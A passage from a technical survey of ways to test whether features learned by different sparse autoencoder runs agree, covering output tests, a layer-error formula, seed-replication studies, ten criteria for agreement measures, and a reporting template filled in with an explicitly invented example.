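Few of the failed features passed with either replacement. Of the 2,048 pairs at layer 6 with at least one cosine of 0.7 or less, only two passed with ridge regression. For 1,953 of them, no feature added from the second SAE brought the sum closer to the original. This is good evidence that splitting explains few of the failures in these settings. It is weaker evidence against the reverse case, where a broad feature in the second SAE covers several narrow ones in the first, because adding features cannot make a broad one narrower. Ridge regression can subtract features, but only if the second SAE has suitable ones to subtract.

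Li fixed the tolerance of 0.25, the random-decoder control and the surrogate control before measuring the three settings, and added the shuffled control and the results at other tolerances afterwards. Li had also planned to check whether features that pass respond to the same kind of object, but could not because more than 90% of the features did not correspond to any labelled object in the photographs.

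### The layer error

The output test has to run the later layers for every removal. A cheaper measure compares the two contributions at the layer where the SAE was trained. Let $z_t$ and $z'_t$ be the codes of the feature and its match on patch $t$, and let $d$ and $d'$ be their decoder directions, both of length 1. Expanding the square gives

$$\frac{\sum_t \|z'_t d' - z_t d\|^2}{\sum_t z_t^2} = \frac{\sum_t z_t'^2 + \sum_t z_t^2 - 2\langle d, d'\rangle \sum_t z_t z'_t}{\sum_t z_t^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

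Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of codes, and $r$ is the length of the match's list divided by the length of the original's. The layer rule predicts that a pair passes the output test if this layer error is at most 0.25.

Suppose the codes have the same overall size, so $r = 1$. The similarities $c$ and $\rho$ multiply, so if both are 0.90, the layer error is $2 - 2 \times 0.81 = 0.38$ and the pair fails. If $c = 0.96$ and $\rho = 0.95$, the error is 0.18 and the pair passes. In the earlier example with two activation vectors, $c$ is 1 but $r$ and $\rho$ are both 0.71, which gives an error of 0.5.

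For a given $c$ and $\rho$, the lowest possible error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, which occurs when $r = c\rho$. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, even if the two features' activations are exactly proportional across patches. To pass the layer rule, a pair needs a decoder cosine of at least 0.87.

Li compared the layer rule with a cosine rule, which predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine at least 0.71. These thresholds came from the setting Li used to develop the test. The table gives the share of pairs for which each rule wrongly predicted the output test:

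| Setting | Cosine rule | Layer rule | Cosine rule, new photographs | Layer rule, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 2.2% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3.4% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% |

The layer rule was also added later, but its advantage held on the new photographs and on a second sample of features. The cosine rule's errors look small partly because most pairs fail clearly. At layer 6, it rejected 53 of the 304 pairs that passed, or 17%. It rarely accepted a pair that failed, which is the more harmful mistake, doing so 4, 1 and 15 times in the three settings.

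Both rules do so well that the output test adds little to the counts. In one planned comparison, Li checked whether the output test's results on two halves of the photographs agreed with each other clearly more often than the cosine rule agreed with the output test. The difference reached the required size in only one setting, by a single pair, and in no setting on the new photographs.

The output test still catches errors that no comparison at the edited layer can. One pair had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and the disagreement persisted on a third set of photographs. In two of the three settings, only one block of the network follows the edited layer, so it is unsurprising that the two errors had a rank correlation of 0.98 in both. The correlation was 0.86 at layer 6, where six blocks follow, and could be lower still for an early layer of a large language model.

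At layer 6, the layer error took 0.01 seconds per pair to compute, and the output test took 1.08 seconds. A practical compromise is to screen all pairs with the layer error and run the output test only on those that someone intends to use.

### Substitution and optimal transport

Another way to test a match is substitution, which replaces a feature's contribution with its match's contribution. A perfect match leaves the output unchanged. The change in output has to be divided by the change from removing the feature altogether, since a feature that hardly affects the output can be replaced with almost anything. If the later layers were linear, this ratio would equal the output error, because both would depend only on the difference between the two contributions. In a real network the ratio and the output error can differ, and substitution has the advantage of keeping the activation vectors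 closer to normal.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses optimal transport to match features in different layers of a language model, then checks the matches by substitution. It represents each feature by the tokens on which the feature is most active, weighted by the feature's codes, and describes every token by its activation vector at one of the two layers. The distance between two features measures how much weight must move, and how far, to turn one weighted set of vectors into the other. Suvorikova and colleagues also use optimal transport, but they move weight between whole features instead of between the tokens of one pair.

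Cao and colleagues report more accurate matches with this method than with decoder directions or a language model's judgement. The method could also match SAEs that differ by seed, but a small distance would not guarantee a pass on the output test. Suppose one feature is active on half of the commas in a text and another feature is active on the rest. The activation vectors at the two sets of commas may be very similar, which would make the distance small, but removing each feature would affect different tokens. The distance also ignores the overall size of the codes, which the layer error includes through $r$.

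For language models, a common measure of a feature's effect is how much next-token loss rises after editing the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues used this measure to show that unstable features matter less. It can support a claim about importance, but it cannot show that two features do the same thing, because editing each one may raise the loss equally by worsening different predictions.

### Conclusions that replicate without the features

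In many studies, researchers use an SAE to reach a conclusion about a network and don't need its individual features afterward. In these cases, the relevant check is to repeat the whole analysis with a new SAE and see whether the conclusion holds.

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, did this with four SAE seeds. The network they studied reads signals from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. One part of it, the direction head, estimates where a neutrino came from, and the researchers added an uncertainty head that predicts the size of the error. In each SAE they searched afresh for features with a given role, such as responding to bright events with little noise:

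| Finding | Seeds in which it held |
|---|---|
| A feature for bright, clean events exists | 4 of 4 |
| That feature passes every validation check | 3 of 4 |
| Removing it barely changes the estimated direction | 4 of 4 |
| Removing it raises the predicted error | 4 of 4 |
| A feature for noisy events passes every check | 1 of 4 |

The conclusion about bright, clean events is well supported, even though the feature has a different index in every SAE and the researchers did not match directions. If they had used only the first seed, the noise feature would have looked equally convincing.

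*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) provides weaker evidence, from small networks that learn to satisfy differential equations. SAEs with different seeds had an average matched cosine of only 0.33 to 0.37, and 1% to 2% of features matched above 0.7. This agreement is not far above chance, since the nearest of 512 random directions in 128 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.26 with a given direction. Yet 80% of the effect of removing a feature fell within 32% of the equation's domain on average, compared with 59% for principal components. Patil and colleagues conclude that this localisation is a property of the network and not of any particular SAE.

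However, they measured its stability across networks trained from different seeds, not across SAEs on one network. Each network had its own SAE, so this is indirect evidence at best. They also report that the variation between networks was below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but their results table lists spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, perhaps because it pools different physical quantities. In addition, the features most closely tied to a physical quantity were, by the paper's own definition, slightly less localised on average than comparable features chosen without regard to that quantity. Localised effects may therefore be common to sparse features in general, in which case the finding would recur in any SAE, whatever features it had learned.

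The seed can also affect whether a method appears to work. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studies AION-1, which receives galaxy images along with a mask marking where a survey detected an object. Moving the mask off the galaxy makes the model predict far too little light. Kendiukhov built steering vectors from the SAE features that responded most to a correct mask, and measured how much of the lost light they restored. Three SAEs with identical settings and different seeds restored 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. A much simpler vector, the average difference between activations with correct and displaced masks, restored 64.3%, so the SAE vectors nearly matched this baseline with two seeds and fell well short with the third.

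All 15 SAEs, which varied in width and sparsity, steered better than a random vector, but only two beat the simple baseline. Reconstruction quality did not predict which SAEs would steer well. The finding that SAE features carry some useful signal therefore replicates, but comparing SAEs with the baseline requires several seeds.

### Effects that recur in the wrong place

A replication can also reproduce the general pattern of an effect without finding the features that were supposed to explain it. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that features for candidate rhyme words are active in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break, before the model writes the line that will end in the rhyme. They found that editing these features changed the rhyme only when the edit was made at the line break, and took this as evidence of planning.

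*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tried a similar edit on seven combinations of small open models and transcoders. In all seven, the edit worked at only one position, as in the original, but that position was the last or second-to-last token of the prompt, right next to the rhyme word. Edits at the line break had no effect on the rhyme, and Jacopin found no features there that predicted it. Random features also had their largest effect at the end of the prompt, though it was much smaller, so a single effective position is not evidence of planning.

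The transcoders might have missed the planning features. To check, Jacopin replaced the entire activation vector at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, so missing features are an unlikely explanation in these models. Jacopin's findings don't refute the original result, because the models were far smaller and Jacopin had to select features by their decoder directions instead of tracing them back from a finished line.

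Features can also recur without having the expected effect. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) searched Gemma 2 for translation features under four combinations of prompt, source and target language. It found 22 features in all four searches, but only one consistently improved translation when amplified and worsened it when removed. These searches varied the languages, not the SAE's seed, but features that recur across seeds may also lack the expected effect.

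### Inputs, tolerance and weak effects

The output test compares features on one set of inputs, and its result may not hold for others. About 97% of Li's pairs had the same result on four separate groups of 250 photographs, so the choice of photographs mattered little. But all the photographs showed everyday scenes, and two features that agree on them could still differ on medical scans or satellite images.

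Whether matched features appear to do the same thing also depends on which output is tested. In the neutrino network, removing the feature for bright, clean events shifted the error in the estimated direction by only 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated features did. A test of this feature and its match would therefore compare two negligible changes if it used the direction head, but substantial ones if it used the uncertainty head.

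Any tolerance is partly arbitrary, and changing it moves the results considerably:

| Setting | Passed at 0.1 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 34% | 41% | 46% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 61% | 70% | 75% |

The order of the settings stays the same, so comparisons between them are more reliable than any single percentage. Reporting the distribution of output errors would avoid the choice.

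Because the output error adds up squared effects, a few strong activations can dominate it. Suppose removing a feature has a squared effect of 100 on one image and 0.4 on each of 50 others. A match that reproduces the strong effect exactly but is inactive on all the other images has an error of $20/120$, or 0.17, so it passes. Computing the error separately for strong and weak activations would show that the match misses the weak ones.

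The error is unstable for weak features because it is divided by a very small effect. Li required each feature to be active on at least eight images in each of two sets and to have a minimum effect, which every sampled feature easily exceeded. Many features in a language model would not qualify so easily. The precautions for correlating rare features, such as requiring each feature to be active in a minimum number of documents, apply here too.

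## Criteria for a sound agreement measure

Every measure discussed so far fails in some known situation, and there seems to be no published standard for judging how well they compare two dictionaries. Older work on distances, benchmarks and clustering supplies most of what such a standard needs. The ten criteria proposed here combine that work with the evidence on SAEs, and no single source lists them all.

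### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, ask three things of a distance $d$ between two networks' activation vectors. It should be zero exactly when the two are equivalent in the chosen sense, it should be the same in both directions, and it should obey the triangle inequality:

$$d(A, C) \le d(A, B) + d(B, C).$$

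Linear regression is not symmetric, because network A may predict network B better than B predicts A. CCA, RSA and CKA are symmetric but can violate the triangle inequality. Methods that group networks often rely on this inequality, which guarantees that two networks close to a third are also fairly close to each other.

One minus the cosine similarity also violates the triangle inequality. For directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each neighbouring pair is 0.29 apart, but the outer two are 1 apart, which is more than $0.29 + 0.29$. Using the angle as the distance fixes this, because the two 45-degree angles add up to 90. Williams and colleagues fix similarity scores the same way, by taking the arccosine.

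Their proof also covers reordering columns and flipping signs, so the arccosine of PW-MCC is a true distance between dictionaries of equal width. They do not discuss SAEs, but the result applies to them directly. If runs A and B have a PW-MCC of $s$, and so do B and C, then the PW-MCC of A and C is at least $2s^2 - 1$, provided that $s$ is at least 0.71. This minimum is 0.62 when $s$ is 0.9, but only 0.34 when $s$ is 0.82.

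### Benchmarks with a known answer

A measure can satisfy all three axioms and still miss the differences that matter. Ding and colleagues therefore test whether a measure responds to changes that affect a network's behaviour and ignores changes that don't. On benchmarks containing 30,480 examples, they compute the rank correlation between the measured distance and the difference in some behaviour, such as a classifier's accuracy. On one set of models, none of the measures did significantly better than chance.

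The largest such comparison, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), applies six tests to 24 measures. Two tests use the networks' predictions, and the other four use networks or layers whose relative similarity should be known in advance. In one of these four, some networks are trained on correct labels and others on random ones, and a good measure should give higher similarity within each group than between groups.

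No measure was best for every type of data. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. Small choices in how a measure is defined also mattered. Two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first normalise the overall size of the activations, but in one graph network they scored 0.63 and $-0.18$ for tracking differences in output, where 1 would be perfect.

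These tests use activation vectors from the last layer, so the rankings are weak evidence about dictionaries. The method can still be applied to dictionaries, because pairs with a known true agreement are easy to construct.

### Chance correction in clustering

Comparing two dictionaries is much like comparing two clusterings of the same items. The groups have no natural order, and one clustering may split a group that the other keeps whole. A simple score, the Rand index, is the share of item pairs that both clusterings put together or both keep apart.

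If two people each sort 100 items at random into 10 groups of 10, their Rand index will average 0.83. With 50 groups of two, it will average 0.98, because both groupings separate almost every pair. The adjusted Rand index applies the chance correction already described for matched directions, so random groupings average 0 whatever the group sizes.

Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova (2019), in *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices*, call this property a constant baseline. They consider it as important as monotonicity, which requires the score to rise whenever one clustering becomes more like the other.

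A news service had to choose between two algorithms for grouping articles into events. The first scored higher on the Rand index (0.9915 against 0.9901), but the second scored higher on the adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance (0.62 against 0.60), and did better in an experiment with real users. However, the first scored higher on adjusted mutual information, another chance-corrected measure, so correcting for chance does not guarantee a good choice.

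### The ten criteria

1. The researcher states the claim and the changes that the score should ignore. *Selecting a classification performance measure (2024)* draws a similar line between properties that are mathematically convenient and properties that the research problem demands. To test a measure, apply each supposedly harmless change to one dictionary and check that the score stays the same, then apply a change that matters and check that it falls. Klabunde and colleagues give an example of a mismatch in their survey. A measure that ignores the order of columns is useless for comparing class probabilities, because two classifiers that are certain of different classes would look equivalent.

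2. A reordered and rescaled copy scores 1. Order and scale are arbitrary in an SAE, so they should cost nothing. The test is to shuffle the features, multiply each decoder direction by a random positive number and divide its codes by the same number. CKA on codes fails. With two uncorrelated features of equal variance, multiplying one feature's codes by ten lowers CKA to 0.71.

3. A null that goes through the same steps as the real comparison scores about 0. Otherwise a reader cannot tell how much of a score is agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis? (2026)* applies the shuffling calibration of Gröger and colleagues to every measure it uses, so all its measures share a zero point. Mean maximum cosine fails, since unrelated dictionaries in 768 dimensions can score 0.15 or, with a shared offset, 0.46.

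4. The score rises with true overlap. Build pairs of dictionaries that share 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their features, fill the rest with random directions, and check that the scores come out in order. Then repeat the test with SAEs trained on planted features. Raw CKA can fail, because two networks that share 70% of their features may score higher than two that share all of them.

5. The score does not depend on width, sample size or the number of candidates. To check, vary each of these while keeping the planted overlap fixed. Raw CKA fails here too. Distances can have the same weakness: in one comparison of image networks by Williams and colleagues, a distance that ignores rotations was still growing at 10,000 images.

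6. Unmatched features count, and the report gives both directions. Take two identical dictionaries of 1,000 features and add 15,000 random directions to the second. All of the first dictionary's features have a match, but only 6% of the second's do. The general formula behind PW-MCC, as Song and colleagues define it, divides by the smaller width and so still gives 1. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations (2023)* describes an alternative for networks of different sizes, which is to pad the smaller one with zeros. Applied to dictionaries, this divides the total cosine by $\sqrt{n_A n_B}$ and gives 0.25.

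7. The analysis separates splitting and rotation from absence, because only absence means that one run found something the other did not. The test is to make three altered copies of a dictionary. In the first, split one feature into three perpendicular ones. In the second, rotate a perpendicular pair by 45 degrees, and in the third, replace a feature with a random direction. The share of cosines above 0.7 counts the rotated features as matched, at 0.71, and the split feature as missing, at 0.58, just like the one that really is missing.

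8. The score reflects activity and effect as well as direction. Li's copies with reassigned encoders provide the test. PW-MCC gives them a perfect 1, although none of their pairs passed the output test.

9. The report says how much each feature counts. Song and colleagues give the average cosine of matched features in five bands of activity. If every feature counts equally, the overall average is 0.83. If every band counts equally, it is 0.79. If features count in proportion to how often they are active, it is about 0.89 (a rough estimate from the middle of each band). CKA fails unless the researcher adds an explanation, because the score alone does not reveal its heavy weighting of high-variance components.

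10. The score comes with its uncertainty over independent runs, and the researcher computes it on held-out data. Five runs give ten pairs, but the pairs share runs and so are not ten independent results. Recomputing the average with each run left out in turn shows how much depends on any one of them. Resampling runs with replacement is a poor substitute because it can pair a run with itself. Anything chosen from data, such as partners or thresholds, needs fresh data for scoring. Code correlation fails when the researcher picks and scores the partners on the same text.

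The four properties that Joshi and colleagues propose overlap with several items here, mainly those on the null, planted overlap and unmatched features.

### How the existing measures do

The ratings below assume the usual form of each measure. Cosines have no chance correction, code correlation uses nearest-neighbour matching, subspace overlap uses feature groups fixed in advance, and CKA takes codes as input. "Calibrated" means corrected by shuffling the inputs.

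The first table covers the claim and the weighting:

| Measure | Claim it suits | What counts most |
|---|---|---|
| Mean maximum cosine | Each direction in A has a close neighbour in B | Every feature equally, dead ones included |
| PW-MCC | Same list of directions | Every feature equally, dead ones included |
| Threshold share | Same list, to a stated tolerance | Features near the threshold |
| Code correlation | Same activity | Every feature equally, but strong activations within each |
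| Subspace overlap | Same subspace for a group | Every dimension of the subspace equally |
| Raw or calibrated CKA | Similar relations between inputs | High-variance components |
| Output test | Same effect when removed | Every pair equally, but strong effects within each |

The second covers the criteria that depend on the measure itself:

| Measure | Copy scores 1 | Null scores 0 | Rises with overlap | Unmoved by size | Counts unmatched | Separates splits and rotations | Activity and effect |
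|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean maximum cosine | Yes | No | Partly | Nearly | If run both ways | No | No |
| PW-MCC | Yes | No | Yes | Nearly | Equal widths only | No | No |
| Threshold share | Yes | In large spaces | Yes | Nearly | If run both ways | No | No |
| Code correlation | Yes | No | Yes | No | If run both ways | No | Activity |
| Subspace overlap | Yes | No | Small groups only | No | No | Partly | No |
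| Raw CKA | If only reordered | No | No | No | No | No | Activity, pooled |
| Calibrated CKA | If only reordered | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Activity, pooled |
| Output test | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Mostly | If run both ways | With group replacements | Yes |

Any of these measures can meet the last criterion if the researcher trains enough runs and holds out data.

The output test does best on these criteria, but it cannot replace the other measures. It needs another measure to supply the candidate pairs, it takes far longer to run, and nobody seems to have tried it on planted features. PW-MCC's main fault is easy to correct by subtracting a null baseline. Calibration corrects CKA's zero point, but the score still does not show which features match.

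### Criteria that pull against each other

No measure can satisfy all of these criteria, because some of them conflict. Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues prove one such conflict in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (2022), for scores that compare two yes-or-no labellings. The theorem applies directly to features if we record only whether each one is active on each token.

Let the score be 1 for identical patterns over $n$ tokens, and suppose feature A is active on one token only. Let $p$ be its score against a feature active on one different token, $r$ its score against a feature active on two different tokens, and $q$ its score against a feature active on A's token and one other. A constant baseline requires a random feature with one active token to score the same, on average, as a random feature with two:

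$$\frac{1 + (n-1)p}{n} = \frac{2q + (n-2)r}{n}.$$

Let feature C be active on a single token other than A's, and let B be active on both A's token and C's. If 1 minus the score is a distance, the triangle inequality gives $1 - p \le 2(1 - q)$, or $2q - 1 \le p$. Substituting for $2q$ from the first equation gives $p \le r$. A feature with two wrong tokens would then score at least as well as one with a single wrong token, which violates monotonicity. So a score cannot have all three properties at once: a constant baseline, monotonicity and linear conversion to a distance.

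The correlation between two such patterns has a constant baseline of zero, but it is not a distance. Its arccosine is a distance and has a very nearly constant baseline. Researchers can therefore report the correlation and use the arccosine only to group many runs.

Criteria can also conflict because they test different claims. If two runs differ by a rotation within the same subspace, a score for "the same list of features" should fall but a score for "the same subspace" should not, so one number can't measure both. Weighting features by activity steadies the score but gives rare features less influence. A null with the real covariance removes agreement that comes only from high-variance directions, but if the network uses those directions, some of that agreement is genuine.

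### A short profile or one number

These conflicts are a reason to report a few scores side by side. CKA's ranks of first, eighth and 11th are another, since they show that a measure that works well in one setting can be mediocre in another.

There is still a good case for a single number. A benchmark has to rank its entries, and a researcher tuning an SAE has to pick one setting. Song and colleagues point out that the reconstruction error of a TopK SAE keeps falling as $k$ grows, so it cannot identify the best $k$, whereas PW-MCC peaks at an intermediate value. The news service also needed one score, because testing every candidate on users would have cost too much. A profile also makes it easier for authors to report only the most favorable figure in the abstract.

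Researchers can fix the last problem simply by naming the headline score before training and reporting the rest of the profile regardless of the results. One chance-corrected PW-MCC over live features is probably enough to rank many SAEs of the same width on the same network, but a claim about what a network has learned needs the profile.

### A reporting template, filled in

A report should also give the code and the rules for selecting data. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had an AI system re-run 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. In one of the agents' projects, a correlation reported as 0.66 was 0.72 on replication, and the original had used only a subset of the examples.

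The template uses an invented comparison. A team has labelled the features of SAE A and wants to know whether the labels also fit SAE B, which has the same width and decomposes the same 768-dimensional layer. The team trained three more SAEs to measure uncertainty.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A label written for a feature in A also fits its partner in B |
| Agreement needed | Same activity on the same text |
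| Changes ignored | Order, positive scale, small differences in direction |
| What differs between runs | Starting weights and data order |
| What the runs share | Network, text source, width (16,384), active features per token (64) |
| PW-MCC before training | 0.14, the same as for random directions |
| Live features | 15,200 in A and 14,800 in B, each active in at least 10 test documents |
| Data | Partners chosen on half the documents, all scores from the other half |
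| Headline score, chosen in advance | One-to-one partners with a code correlation of at least 0.8: 8,816 pairs, or 58% of A and 60% of B |
| Null | 4% for two SAEs trained on Gaussian surrogate data, so 56% of A after correction |
| Spread over runs | 55% to 61% across the ten pairs of five SAEs, and 57% to 59% for the average with one SAE left out |
| By activity | 31% of the rarest third of A's features, 62% of the middle third, 81% of the most active third |
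| Directions | PW-MCC of 0.74, with 0.30 for the surrogate pair, so 0.63 after correction |
| Split features | Another 12% of A, each reproduced by a sum of at most three features in B |
| Mixed features | Another 4% of A, reproduced only if coefficients may be negative |
| No counterpart found | 26% of A, or 3,952 features |
| Effect | 231 of 300 sampled pairs passed the output test (77%, give or take 5 points), and none of 300 shuffled pairs did |
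| Materials | Code, all five dictionaries and the list of test documents |

The team could word its verdict like this:

Labels for 58% of A's live features carry over to B, compared with the 4% expected without shared sparse structure. Most labels for common features carry over, but most labels for rare ones do not. Another 16% of A's features correspond to small groups in B and need new labels. We found no counterpart for the remaining 26%. In about a quarter of the matched pairs, removing A's feature has a different effect from removing B's, so anyone who wants to edit the network with B should test each feature first. All the SAEs learned from the same text source, and we do not know whether the matches would hold with a different one.
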